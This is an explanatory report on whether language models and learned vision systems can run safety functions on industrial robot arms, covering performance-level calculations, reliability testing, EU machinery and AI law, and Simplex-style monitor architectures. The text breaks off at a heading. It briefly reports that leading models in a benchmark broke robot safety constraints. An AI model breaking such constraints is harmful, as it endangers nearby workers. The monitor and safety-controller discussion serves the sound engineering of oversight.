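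These models also get good results through trial and error. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, with very good results after five iterations. In a factory, each iteration would be an unverified program, and the model could write the fifth only after seeing the results of the first four.

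This reading is unworkable for a VLA. A model that produces a chunk of movements every half second would generate 57,600 programs in an eight-hour shift. Nobody could verify them, and they would contain only lists of numbers.

If each plan is a program, a worker who types "clear the chips" is in effect programming the robot, without using manual mode and perhaps without any programming training.

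It makes sense to count a language model's output as a new program unless the part of the system that stays fixed already determines where the arm can go and what it can carry. A tested list of skills does determine this, so choosing from it is like a conventional program taking one of its branches. Code that uses general motion commands in a new way should count as a new program, because the commands alone don't set those limits. The draft's idea of verification hardly applies to a VLA, which has neither a fixed set of paths nor a program that anyone can review.

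The consequences of an unverified movement also depend on the cell. Behind a closed fence, it can mainly damage the blank, the gripper and the milling machine, as long as the arm can't reach or throw anything over the fence. Engineers already accept a similar risk when they watch a new program's first run from outside. In a shared workspace, an unchecked program can invalidate the contact assessment while the worker is standing at the rack.

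### Conventional programs fail too

It would be unfair to expect language models to be perfect when conventional robots are not. Suh and colleagues cite an analysis of 303 incidents involving people and robots, in which unexpected activation accounted for more than 60 per cent. Most of those robots presumably ran conventional programs. Conventional software can also be worse at the job, as in Toropov's harder test, where it succeeded in 30 per cent of attempts and the language model in 90 per cent.

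Variable output isn't dangerous in itself. The loading arm can pick the steel blank or the aluminium one first without affecting anyone's safety, provided the integrator has allowed for both. Human operators vary too, and nobody expects a technician with a teach pendant to move the arm along the same path twice.

This argument is convincing when nobody's safety depends on the model's output, but weaker when the model has to respect a mode, keep a distance or respond to a stop command, partly because its faults are harder to repair. If a conventional program swings the arm too close to the machine door, an engineer can usually reproduce the fault, then find and change the instruction that causes it without affecting the other skills. A learned model has no single instruction to correct, and retraining it can introduce new problems. When Suh and colleagues trained VLAs with blacked-out images,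 the models completed more tasks under some camera faults, but in other conditions they touched or disturbed more of the objects around them. An integrator who retrains a model to fix one fault therefore has to test everything else again.

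## How reliable must a safety function be, and could a learned model be shown to reach that level?

A Class II robot such as the loading arm generally needs safety functions at PL d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Conventional circuits can do far better, and engineers can show this with data sheets and a short calculation. A learned model might be reliable enough for a narrow task, but the same calculation can't show it, because it counts hardware failures and a model fails mostly through errors in what it has learned. The main alternative is testing, which takes millions of hours, and the results are valid only while the model and its surroundings stay the same.

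In the machine shop, a learned safety function would most likely replace the ceiling sensor that monitors the open side of the cell. A supplier might, for example, offer an ordinary camera and a neural network trained to recognise people.

### How engineers calculate a performance level

ISO 13849-1 allows any recognised calculation method but offers a simplified one with four inputs. IFA (2017), a handbook from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains the method for the 2015 edition. The draft validation standard from ISO (2026) still builds on it.

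The first input is the category, which describes how the circuit is built and what happens when a part fails.

| Category | Typical structure | Effect of a single fault | Highest possible PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | Can disable the safety function | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | The same, but less likely | c |
| 2 | One channel, checked regularly by test equipment | Can disable the function until the next check | d |
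| 3 | Two channels | Function still works, but some faults stay undetected | e |
| 4 | Two channels with thorough monitoring | Function still works, even if undetected faults build up | e |

The second input is the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTF<sub>D</sub>) of each channel. Failure rates add up along a channel, so its MTTF<sub>D</sub> is shorter than that of its weakest part. If a gate switch has an MTTF<sub>D</sub> of 150 years, the logic 300 years and the contactor (a heavy-duty relay that cuts the power) 100 years, then

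1/MTTF<sub>D</sub> = 1/150 + 1/300 + 1/100 = 1/50

The channel fails dangerously once in 50 years on average, or 2.3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> times per hour. Except in category 4, designers may not claim a mean time to dangerous failure of more than 100 years per channel, however good the parts are. At 100 years, a single channel without tests fails dangerously 1.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> times per hour, which is slightly too often for PL d, so it needs testing or a second channel to reach that level.

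Diagnostic coverage, the third input, is the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. Coverage below 60 per cent counts as none, and 99 per cent or more counts as high. The system must also stop the machine before a detected fault can hurt anyone.

The last input covers common-cause failures, in which one event disables both channels. Designers score their circuit against eight countermeasures and need at least 65 points out of 100. For example, using different technologies in the two channels earns 20 points, and keeping their wiring apart earns 15. According to IFA, designers who reach 65 points can assume that no more than 2 per cent of dangerous failures affect both channels. If the share were 10 per cent, the second channel would provide almost no benefit.

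Together, the four inputs give the PFHd, and the PFHd gives the performance level:

| Performance level | PFHd (dangerous failures per hour) | Average interval at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 11 years |
| c | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 38 years |
| d | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | 114 years |
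| e | Below 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1,140 years |

### What ISO 10218 requires

Under the 2025 edition of Part 1, safety functions on a Class II robot still need PL d or SIL 2, while those on a small, slow Class I robot need only PL b or SIL 1. The 2011 edition also required redundancy by default, so that no single fault could disable a safety function. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an article by a member of the ISO committee, reports that the committee dropped this requirement after years of debate. A Class II safety function may now have a single channel if its PFHd is below 4.43 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, or one dangerous failure in about 258 years. This limit is the PFHd of a category 2 circuit with an MTTF<sub>D</sub> of 62 years and tests that detect 90 per cent of dangerous failures. KEBA's specialists, who described the same limit in the draft, wondered whether single-channel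 designs would now spread to other industries.

Annex C lists the mandatory and optional safety functions, with the event that triggers each and the intended result. The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) marks the annex as normative, so manufacturers have to follow it. Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011, according to Machine Design. Part 2 gives each function a default performance level for the finished cell. According to IBF Solutions, a designer may depart from the default only after a fuller risk assessment with more paperwork.

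Clause 5.3.5 covers parameters, the settings an integrator enters for a safety function, such as a speed limit. Hartmann and colleagues report that the clause calls for ways to verify them, including checksums. A checksum is a short code the control system calculates from all the settings. If someone raises the speed limit from 250 to 350 mm/s, the checksum changes, and a technician can see that the configuration differs from the one the integrator validated.

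An integrator could also calculate a checksum of the weights in the camera's neural network. This would reveal an unannounced update, but it wouldn't show whether the original weights worked well.

### An emergency stop in numbers

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a worked example of an emergency stop, published by Siemens, as a reference. All figures are in billionths (10<sup>−9</sup>) of a dangerous failure per hour.

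| Stage | Components | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 0.906 | 0.119 |
| Evaluation | Safety controller (2.00), input module (1.00), output module (2.00) | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Reaction | Two contactors that cut the power | 1.45 | 7.30 |
| **Total** | | **7.35** | **12.4** |

By the first method, the chain fails dangerously about once in 15,500 years. This is an average rate, so if 15,500 machines had the same circuit, about one a year would fail to stop when someone pressed the button. It doesn't predict how long any one button will last.

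The two standards' figures for the same contactors differ by a factor of five, partly because the second calculation assumes that a tenth of dangerous failures affect both contactors. Such figures are estimates, but the difference hardly matters here because even the higher total is about 80 times better than PL d requires.

If the machine shop replaced the button with the supplier's camera, the other stages would use less than 1 per cent of the PL d allowance, leaving the rest for the camera. The complete chain would still reach PL d if the camera system missed people less than 0.99 times per million hours.

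### Faults in the parts and faults in the design

The figures for the emergency stop cover random hardware faults, such as contacts that weld together or a transistor that burns out. Each part fails at an unpredictable time, but engineers know the average failure rate from experience with many similar parts.

Systematic faults are mistakes in the specification, design, installation or maintenance. A design fault is present in every copy of the product until someone changes the design. IFA warns that even the best failure probability is worthless if designers neglect systematic faults. The committee member in ELE Times says that in complex technology they are a greater concern than random faults.

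A model's errors are systematic. Suppose the neural network's training data included few images of people in grey overalls in front of grey milling machines, and it fails to recognise a worker who fits that description. No hardware has failed, so replacing the camera and computer would not correct the error. The computer could have a PFHd low enough for PL e while the network repeatedly missed the same worker.

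These errors can look random, because nobody knows when a worker in grey will walk in. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, explains why it still makes sense to talk about a failure rate. The program is fixed, and its answer to a given input is either right or wrong, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the wrong answers do too. The rate therefore depends on both the model and its surroundings, and no data sheet can provide it.

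Redundancy helps much less with this kind of fault, because two copies of the network given the same image will miss the same person. Their common-cause failure rate is close to 100 per cent.

The usual protection against systematic faults in software is a disciplined development process. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) notes that the aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, but that meeting such objectives doesn't directly demonstrate any particular failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini had earlier found it astonishing, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that users of IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what its recommended practices proved about the finished system.

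Conventional safety software therefore doesn't have a proven failure rate either, so rejecting a learned model for that reason alone would be unfair. But conventional software is easier to check. An engineer can specify that the gate program must cut the power if either circuit opens, and a reviewer can compare every line of code with that rule. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for which pixels make up a person, so developers use training images in place of a specification. Reviewers also can't check the model's weights line by line as they would code.

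### How much testing would it take?

If reviewers can't inspect the model, they can still run it and count its failures. Suppose the camera system has a constant dangerous failure rate λ. The probability that it runs for T hours without a dangerous failure is

P = e<sup>−λT</sup>

To be 95 per cent confident that λ is below a limit, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it. Setting P to 0.05 gives

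T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For PL d, the limit is 10<sup>−6</sup> per hour, so the test takes about 3 million hours.

| Target | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One robot | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL b (Class I) | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| PL d (Class II) | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| Class II without redundancy | 4.43 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 6.8 million | 772 years | 9 months |
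| PL e | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |

These times assume the robots run day and night. One dangerous failure during the PL d test would raise the requirement from 3 million to 4.7 million hours, if the developers left the model unchanged.

The classic papers on this subject reach pessimistic conclusions because they deal with much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculate an expected test time of 1.14 million years for one copy, or 114 years for 10,000 copies, and conclude that statistical methods can't quantify software reliability at this level. But they call a system "ultrareliable" only if it fails less than once in ten million hours, which is also the threshold for PL e. PL d falls in their "moderate" range. They also assumed that testers could rarely afford more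 than ten copies of the system, whereas a large robot maker could have thousands of arms in use.

Running a thousand robots for four months is therefore expensive but possible. The supplier could install the camera next to the existing safety sensor, let only the existing sensor stop the arm, and record every person the camera missed. Without that sensor, most misses would go unnoticed, because a worker the camera misses is usually unhurt.

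### When the hours don't count

A failure-free test supports a claim only about the model tested, in places like those where it was tested. Correcting an error produces a different model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so confidence in the new version requires another long run without failures. The VLAs that Suh and colleagues retrained had this problem. With 1,000 robots, a supplier that updated its model every three months would never complete the PL d test.

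Patching also has diminishing returns. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed in 1993, running time increased nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, but the estimated time between failures increased less than fourfold. Common faults appear first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation.

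Results also don't transfer easily between sites. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict the difference. A camera that has worked for years in bright car factories could work poorly in a machine shop where low winter sun shines through the door and oil mist collects on the lens.

Most hours may not test the model at all, because it can only miss someone when a person approaches the arm. If nobody does so on the night shift, a third of the test provides no evidence. The test's value depends on how many approaches it includes and how varied they are. At four approaches an hour, PL d means missing fewer than one in four million. The test then needs about 12 million approaches, including people who crouch, carry boxes or reach round the rack in the proportions that will occur in use.

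Failures may also be correlated. The calculation treats 1,000 robots as 1,000 separate trials, but they all run the same model. If their owners all buy the same new work jackets, the robots could all start missing people at the same time. Errors are also correlated across successive images of one person approaching a robot. Suppose the network misses a person in 1 per cent of images. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing someone five times in a row would be one in ten billion. But the worker is wearing the same overalls in the same light in all five images, so if the network misses the first, it will probably miss the rest.

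### Can other evidence shorten the test?

Simulation can test the approaches much faster. If replaying one approach takes five seconds, 100 computers can replay 12 million in a week. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that accelerated testing works for systems that receive few inputs, though they considered such systems rare in real-time control. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle" that decides whether each answer was right. For the camera, testers would have to show that simulated workers look enough like real ones, including in the unusual cases that the network is likely to get wrong.

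Prior evidence can also shorten the test. Suppose reviews and proofs have convinced assessors that a small safety program has a 90 per cent chance of having no faults, and that any fault would cause at least one failure per million hours. By Bayes' rule, about 750,000 failure-free hours reduce the chance of a fault from 10 to 5 per cent, a quarter of the time needed without that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is best understood as evidence that software may be perfect. This argument suits a 50-line gate program but does little for an image model, because even one error on its 10,000 test images shows that the model isn't perfect.

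A very small program can be tested on every possible input, so its reliability doesn't have to be estimated statistically. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) estimates that a 32-core computer could finish such a test within a day for a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on/off signals, which have about 134 million possible combinations. A small neural network that chose the arm's speed from three coarse distance readings and three switches could be tested the same way.

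Formal verification goes further by mathematically proving a property for a whole range of inputs at once. For a small network, it might prove that the chosen speed never exceeds 250 mm/s when any distance is below one metre. This works because "distance below one metre" is an exact condition. For a camera, the condition would be "there is a person in the image", which nobody knows how to write as a formula. Testing every possible image is also impractical, because even at 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has nearly 10,000 digits.

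Engineers could also combine the camera with a second channel that works differently. Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the channels fail independently, and Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can justify that assumption for separately written programs. Two neural networks trained on similar photographs would probably miss many of the same people.

Littlewood and Strigini point to a more promising combination, in which one channel is complex and the other is simple enough to be possibly perfect. Suppose the camera misses one approach in 10,000, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the simple channel's design contains a fault. In the worst case, a faulty simple channel fails whenever the camera does. The average probability that both miss someone is then at most

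1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 per approach

At four approaches an hour, that is 4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> per hour before counting hardware faults, which falls in the PL b range. To reach PL d, one of the two channels would have to fail less than a quarter as often. This will usually be easier to show for the simple channel, and most of the risk reduction would then come from it.

### Learned perception in practice

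Recent factory and laboratory cells keep learned or unproven perception out of the safety-rated chain, so they are not examples of learned perception certified to a performance level. Bajrami's team used a conventional laser scanner for protection. Ding and colleagues added an obstacle stop based on laser ranging to their robot but excluded it from the safety calculation because nobody had established its performance level, diagnostic coverage or independence. Similarly, they say that a learned monitor that predicts whether a robot can still stop safely can reduce the risk but doesn't by itself provide a certifiable PFHd.

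If the camera's supplier offers the machine shop a certificate, the integrator should check what it covers, whatever legal route the supplier used to get it. A certificate for the computer does not show whether the network recognises people. A certificate for the complete function should state the conditions under which detection works, such as lighting, distance, clothing and posture, and identify the exact version of the model. The robot's handbook must already give the performance level, PFHd, diagnostic coverage and response time for each safety function, so the shop can reasonably expect the same figures for the camera. It should also ask whether the PFHd includes the network's failures to recognise people or only hardware faults.

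The shop may not need a camera that recognises people. The committee member in ELE Times expects the looser rules on redundancy to help new sensors such as 3D time-of-flight cameras, which measure the distance to every point in view. Such a camera can stop the arm when anything larger than, say, a hand comes within 1.1 metres, without identifying it. It would also stop the arm for a trolley, but engineers can specify the rule exactly and test it with a few standard objects.

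## What do the law and newer technical rules say about machine learning in safety functions?

Neither the European Union nor the United States bans machine learning from safety functions, but from 20 January 2027 EU law will require an independent body to assess "self-evolving" machine-learning systems that perform safety functions in new machinery. A language model that only chooses the loading arm's tasks doesn't need this assessment, but one that decides when to slow the arm for a person may well need it. Current technical guidance describes no accepted way for a general-purpose language model to pass.

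### What a listing in the Official Journal is worth

When the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, machines built to that standard gain a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities must assume that such a machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer may choose another technical solution, but must then show in the machine's technical file that the solution meets those requirements.

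ISO 10218 has had this status since 7 September 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* added both parts of the 2025 edition to the list for the Machinery Directive. The same decision abolishes the whole list on 20 January 2027, when the directive expires. The presumption therefore lasts about four and a half months, unless the Commission lists the standard again under the new law.

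The listing had been in doubt. IBF Solutions found that the European standards bodies' website marked both parts as not expected to appear in the Official Journal, and it attributes this to a legal dispute over free public access to standards. This may be why Hartmann and colleagues thought the new edition lacked European endorsement, although CEN decides on endorsement and the Commission decides separately on listing.

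The presumption of conformity also covers only certain requirements. An annex to the European edition of Part 1 matches the standard's clauses to the directive's requirements, and ISO marks some requirements as not covered, including those on noise, explosion and the hazards of mobile machinery. The annex doesn't cover the new law's requirements for self-evolving machines, and the contents list of Part 1 shows no clause on machine learning. Even if the Commission lists the current edition again, an integrator will probably need other evidence that a learned safety function complies.

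The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) lists the new standards that European standards bodies should draft for the new law and the areas in which they should revise existing ones.

### What changes in January 2027

The new law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, though some older guides give the original date of 14 January, which lawmakers later corrected. Lawmakers have also amended the regulation twice, first on goods needed in a crisis and then, in July 2026, on AI. A third set of changes, on digital documents and common specifications, was under negotiation in 2026, as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*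 (2026) shows.

For mode selection, the regulation keeps the directive's rules almost unchanged, including the lockable selector or its equivalent. If a mode lets the machine run with a guard open, the selector must also block every other mode, allow dangerous movement only while someone holds a control, and keep the risk low, for example by limiting speed. Nothing the machine's sensors detect may set off a dangerous movement. In manual mode, the loading arm therefore must not start reaching for the rack when its camera detects a new blank, whether a language model or conventional code processes the image.

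The rules for control systems change more. Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III, the manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function during the risk assessment. Neither the operators nor the machine may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Even if the training data showed that the worker at the rack always stepped back in time, a model couldn't shorten the distance at which the arm stops. The control system must also keep a record of new versions of safety software for five years.

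Three further rules apply to machines that are self-evolving and work with varying degrees of autonomy:

- The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must record data on the decisions of safety software and keep them for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

CEMA, the European farm machinery association, reads the second rule as requiring a record of every decision. A camera system that decided 20 times a second, day and night, would produce about 630 million records a year. These would help investigators work out why the arm failed to slow down only if they included what the camera saw. Investigators couldn't tell from a list of "person" and "no person" decisions that the worker's grey overalls had blended into the background.

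The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (consolidated text, 2026) also requires manufacturers to address psychological stress, as well as dangerous contact, when people and machines share a space. Self-evolving machines must, where relevant, show operators what they are about to do and why. The display used for this should show the skill that the control system has accepted, not the model's description of its plan.

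### When an outside body must assess the machine

Manufacturers check most machinery against the requirements themselves, compile the technical file and attach the CE mark. For the riskiest categories, they need a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six such categories, including vehicle lifts and safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning.

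The sixth category covers machinery with a self-evolving safety system built in. If the machine shop buys a learned person-detection camera as a separate product, the camera's supplier has to get it assessed by an outside body. If the integrator develops the system as part of the cell, the integrator has to get that system assessed, but this does not by itself mean that the arm, fence and gate switch need outside assessment too. The European Union also says that installing a component that has already passed does not by itself require another assessment.

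The notified body can examine a sample of the product, check each machine, or approve and monitor the manufacturer's full quality system. The manufacturer must use one of these procedures even if it follows a listed standard.

A shop that builds a cell for its own use counts as the manufacturer. So does anyone who makes a *substantial modification*, an unplanned physical or digital change that creates a hazard or increases a risk and requires certain new protective measures. Connecting a language model to six tested skills behind a closed fence probably isn't a substantial modification. If the shop then let the model handle sharp tools beside the worker, the cell might need a new scanner and changes to its existing safety control system, which would probably make the modification substantial.

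### Does a frozen model evolve?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a neural network that learned its behaviour in training but no longer learns while it is working. Developers usually sell networks in this state, with the weights fixed after training.

According to the regulation's introduction, the rules on outside assessment shouldn't apply to software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network meets the first condition, but arguably not the second, since nobody programmed its rule for recognising people. The reasons lawmakers give for outside assessment, which include data dependence, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, also partly apply to a frozen network.

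"Self-evolving" suggests a system that changes during use, so a literal reading favours excluding frozen networks. But the purpose of the rule is a reason to include them, because a network that fails to detect people in grey overalls is dangerous whether or not it can still learn. An integrator should ask a notified body about this before building the cell, while the design is still easy to change.

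A language model with fixed weights can save notes and use them the next day, so its behaviour can change even though its weights don't. If those notes affected when the arm slowed down, it would be hard to deny that the safety function was at least partly self-evolving. Updates from the supplier are different because the supplier makes the change. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover any updates the manufacturer foresees when it sells the machine.

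### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI in machinery originally had to meet the Act's full requirements as well as machinery safety law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply to high-risk AI in machinery, mainly those on classification, real-world testing and amendments to other laws. According to EUROGIP, a French body that monitors workplace safety rules in Europe, manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

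The Commission must add rules to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI in products take effect. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* therefore describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. That is a fair description of the plan, but the Commission still has to write the rules. For the first year and a half that the Machinery Regulation applies, learned safety functions may have to meet only its more general requirements.

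The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI used only for automation, convenience or efficiency doesn't count, but AI whose failure would endanger people does. The loading arm's task-choosing model counts as automation when the arm works behind a closed fence, but in a shared workspace it could become a safety component if it were free to pick up a scraper and swing it past the worker, even though nobody intended it to protect anyone.

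AI used as a safety component is high-risk only if the product also requires third-party assessment under its own safety law. If a frozen network doesn't count as self-evolving, the manufacturer therefore normally avoids both assessment by a notified body and the coming rules for high-risk AI.

The limit on the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, so on a literal reading, the Act's more general duties still apply to a model that only chooses tasks. The machine shop, for example, would have to take measures to help its staff understand the AI they work with.

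### The United States

The American standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts both parts of ISO 10218. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no regulation specifically for robots. Its inspectors apply general rules on guarding machines and locking out their power during maintenance, and the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. R15.06 isn't law, but an inspector can cite it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. OSHA doesn't require an outside body to assess a learned safety function before a factory uses it, so how thoroughly the function is checked depends largely on the employer and on what its insurers and customers demand.

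### What the technical guidance allows

IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, barely mentions AI. Its 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among software techniques, rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. This does not ban AI from safety functions, though people sometimes read it that way. The entry concerns software that works out how to respond to a fault, a much narrower task than recognising people, and a developer can still use a "not recommended" technique by justifying it and agreeing its use with the assessor. That justification would still be difficult for a Class II robot, which needs SIL 2 or PL d.

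ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more useful because it separates two questions. Its *usage levels* describe what the AI does in relation to the safety function:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example at the loading arm |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A network decides when the arm slows down for a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but doesn't make its decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in the safety sensor |
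| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A model helps an engineer write the gate program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model's choices determine how often the arm has to stop for people |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model chooses blanks, and separate hardware handles every stop |

Its *technology classes* describe how well engineers can check the AI. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II can't fully meet them, but engineers can identify additional methods to compensate. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known. These classes are unrelated to ISO 10218's two robot classes.

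A small neural network that engineers can test on every possible input could be in Class I. A neural network that only detects people in camera images might reach Class II if its supplier can specify the conditions of use and test it thoroughly. A general-purpose language model belongs in Class III for now, because nobody can specify all the inputs it might receive or show how it will respond to them.

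The report contains guidance, not requirements, so nobody can certify a product to it. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The first part would give assessors requirements to check a product against, but the specification was still in draft in 2025.

### The loading arm in two versions

In the first version, the language model chooses among the tested skills, and the arm works behind its fence. In the second, the fence panel beside the rack has been removed, and the model also decides when to slow the arm for a person.

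| | Chooses tasks only | Also decides when to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a safety function | No | Yes |
| Needs a notified body from January 2027 | No | Yes, if it counts as self-evolving |
| High-risk under the AI Act | No | Yes, if it needs a notified body |
| Usage level in TR 5469 | D | A1 |
| Technology class | III, but this matters little at level D | III, with no adequate methods known |

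The same model is acceptable in the first version but almost impossible to justify in the second. Even if an integrator persuaded a notified body to consider the second version, response time would still be a problem, because a model that takes 1.5 seconds to respond needs about five metres of separation.

Small changes can take away the first version's advantage. If the integrator removes the fence panel but keeps an independent safety sensor, the model's choices may affect how often that sensor has to stop the arm. The model then moves from level D to level C, and the integrator has to check that the safety system can handle the extra stops.

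### Should a robot recognise the limits of its authority?

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, argue that these standards have an important gap. ISO 10218 deals with a robot's physical behaviour, such as its contact forces and emergency stops, but doesn't test whether a system can recognise the limits of its authority, handle an ambiguous instruction or decline a task. In their example, a care-home resident asks a robot for insulin. The robot may be able to fetch the syringe, but it should refuse and call a nurse.

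Eide and Holt propose three layers: tests of the AI model, independent certification of the whole robot, and permission for one robot to do one class of task at one site. A robot would keep that permission only while its record stayed good. Eide and Holt work with Wybe Labs, which developed the second and third layers. They state that the scheme is not a recognised way to comply with the law.

As evidence, they cite a Google DeepMind benchmark in which leading models from 2025, such as GPT-5, all broke at least 30 per cent of the safety constraints for a particular robot body. Gemini 4 Argon has since resisted nearly all the dangerous prompts in a different test, but even much lower failure rates would support their view that a company shouldn't rely on the model alone to refuse.

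The usual reply is that deciding who may give which orders is a matter for management and access control, not machinery safety. A gate switch has to stop the arm whether or not the person who requested the task was allowed to request it. The insulin example is also outside the scope of ISO 10218.

This reply works for the loading arm behind its fence, where an unauthorised request can waste a blank but can't hurt the worker. It works less well in a shared workspace. If a worker there asks the arm to scrape metal chips off the rack, the task changes what might touch the worker's skin, so whether the worker is authorised to request it becomes a matter of physical safety.

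The Machinery Regulation already requires a self-evolving machine to stay within its defined task and movement space, and ISO 10218 requires the handbook to describe the intended use. Neither rule requires the machine to understand its limits. An integrator can meet the first requirement more reliably by limiting the model to a list of permitted skills that it can't edit than by testing how often it refuses tasks outside its limits.

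The thresholds that Eide and Holt suggest also couldn't replace a performance level. In their example, a robot is given more autonomy after 400 supervised hours with no more than one intervention caused by its behaviour. An intervention is usually far less serious than a dangerous failure, but 400 hours is far too short to reveal dangerous failures as rare as PL d requires. The trial could still help the machine shop decide whether the model chooses tasks well enough to run a night shift without a supervisor.

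## Can a separate safety controller make a robot with an AI agent comply?

A separate safety controller can meet the requirements of ISO 10218 on modes, stopping and human override, whichever model chooses the tasks. It can't make the whole application comply, because it measures how the arm moves but doesn't check what the arm is carrying or whether anyone has assessed the task. An integrator can assess the loads and tasks in advance for the loading arm, which has six tested skills, but most of them remain unassessed when a model invents its own tasks.

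### The argument for separation

The argument has three steps:

1. The standards set reliability requirements for safety functions, not for the controller that chooses tasks.
2. Safety functions can run on separate hardware that engineers have validated.
3. An unvalidated model may therefore choose the robot's tasks, provided it can't alter or bypass the safety functions.

The first step is correct as far as reliability goes. The default performance levels that IBF Solutions describes belong to individual safety functions, and choosing the next blank isn't one of them. But whether software performs a safety function depends on the effect of its failure, whatever the software is called. If the risk assessment contains a line such as "the model will not load while the worker is at the rack", the model is performing a safety function and needs a performance level that nobody can show it has.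 An integrator should search the assessment for such lines before building anything.

The second step is ordinary practice, and Universal Robots' arms already work this way. ISO also allows the safety functions for a collaborative task to be in the robot, in a separate protective device, or split between them. An integrator can therefore add a language model to an arm already on the market without changing its safety hardware.

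The third step follows from the first two only if the safety functions protect people well enough *whatever task the model chooses*. This is nearly true behind a closed fence, but in a shared workspace it depends on what the arm is holding.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers had this problem long before language models. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995), by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes their solution, the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the architecture to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

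In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove that a fast one is. They can still use the fast one if a small trusted program prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items, checks that the result is in order, and switches to the slow program if the check fails or time runs out. The final list is then always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

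Robots are harder, because a decision module usually can't check whether a command is correct, only whether the machine would still be recoverable after carrying it out. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is new and sophisticated, and the second uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

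### How the switch decides

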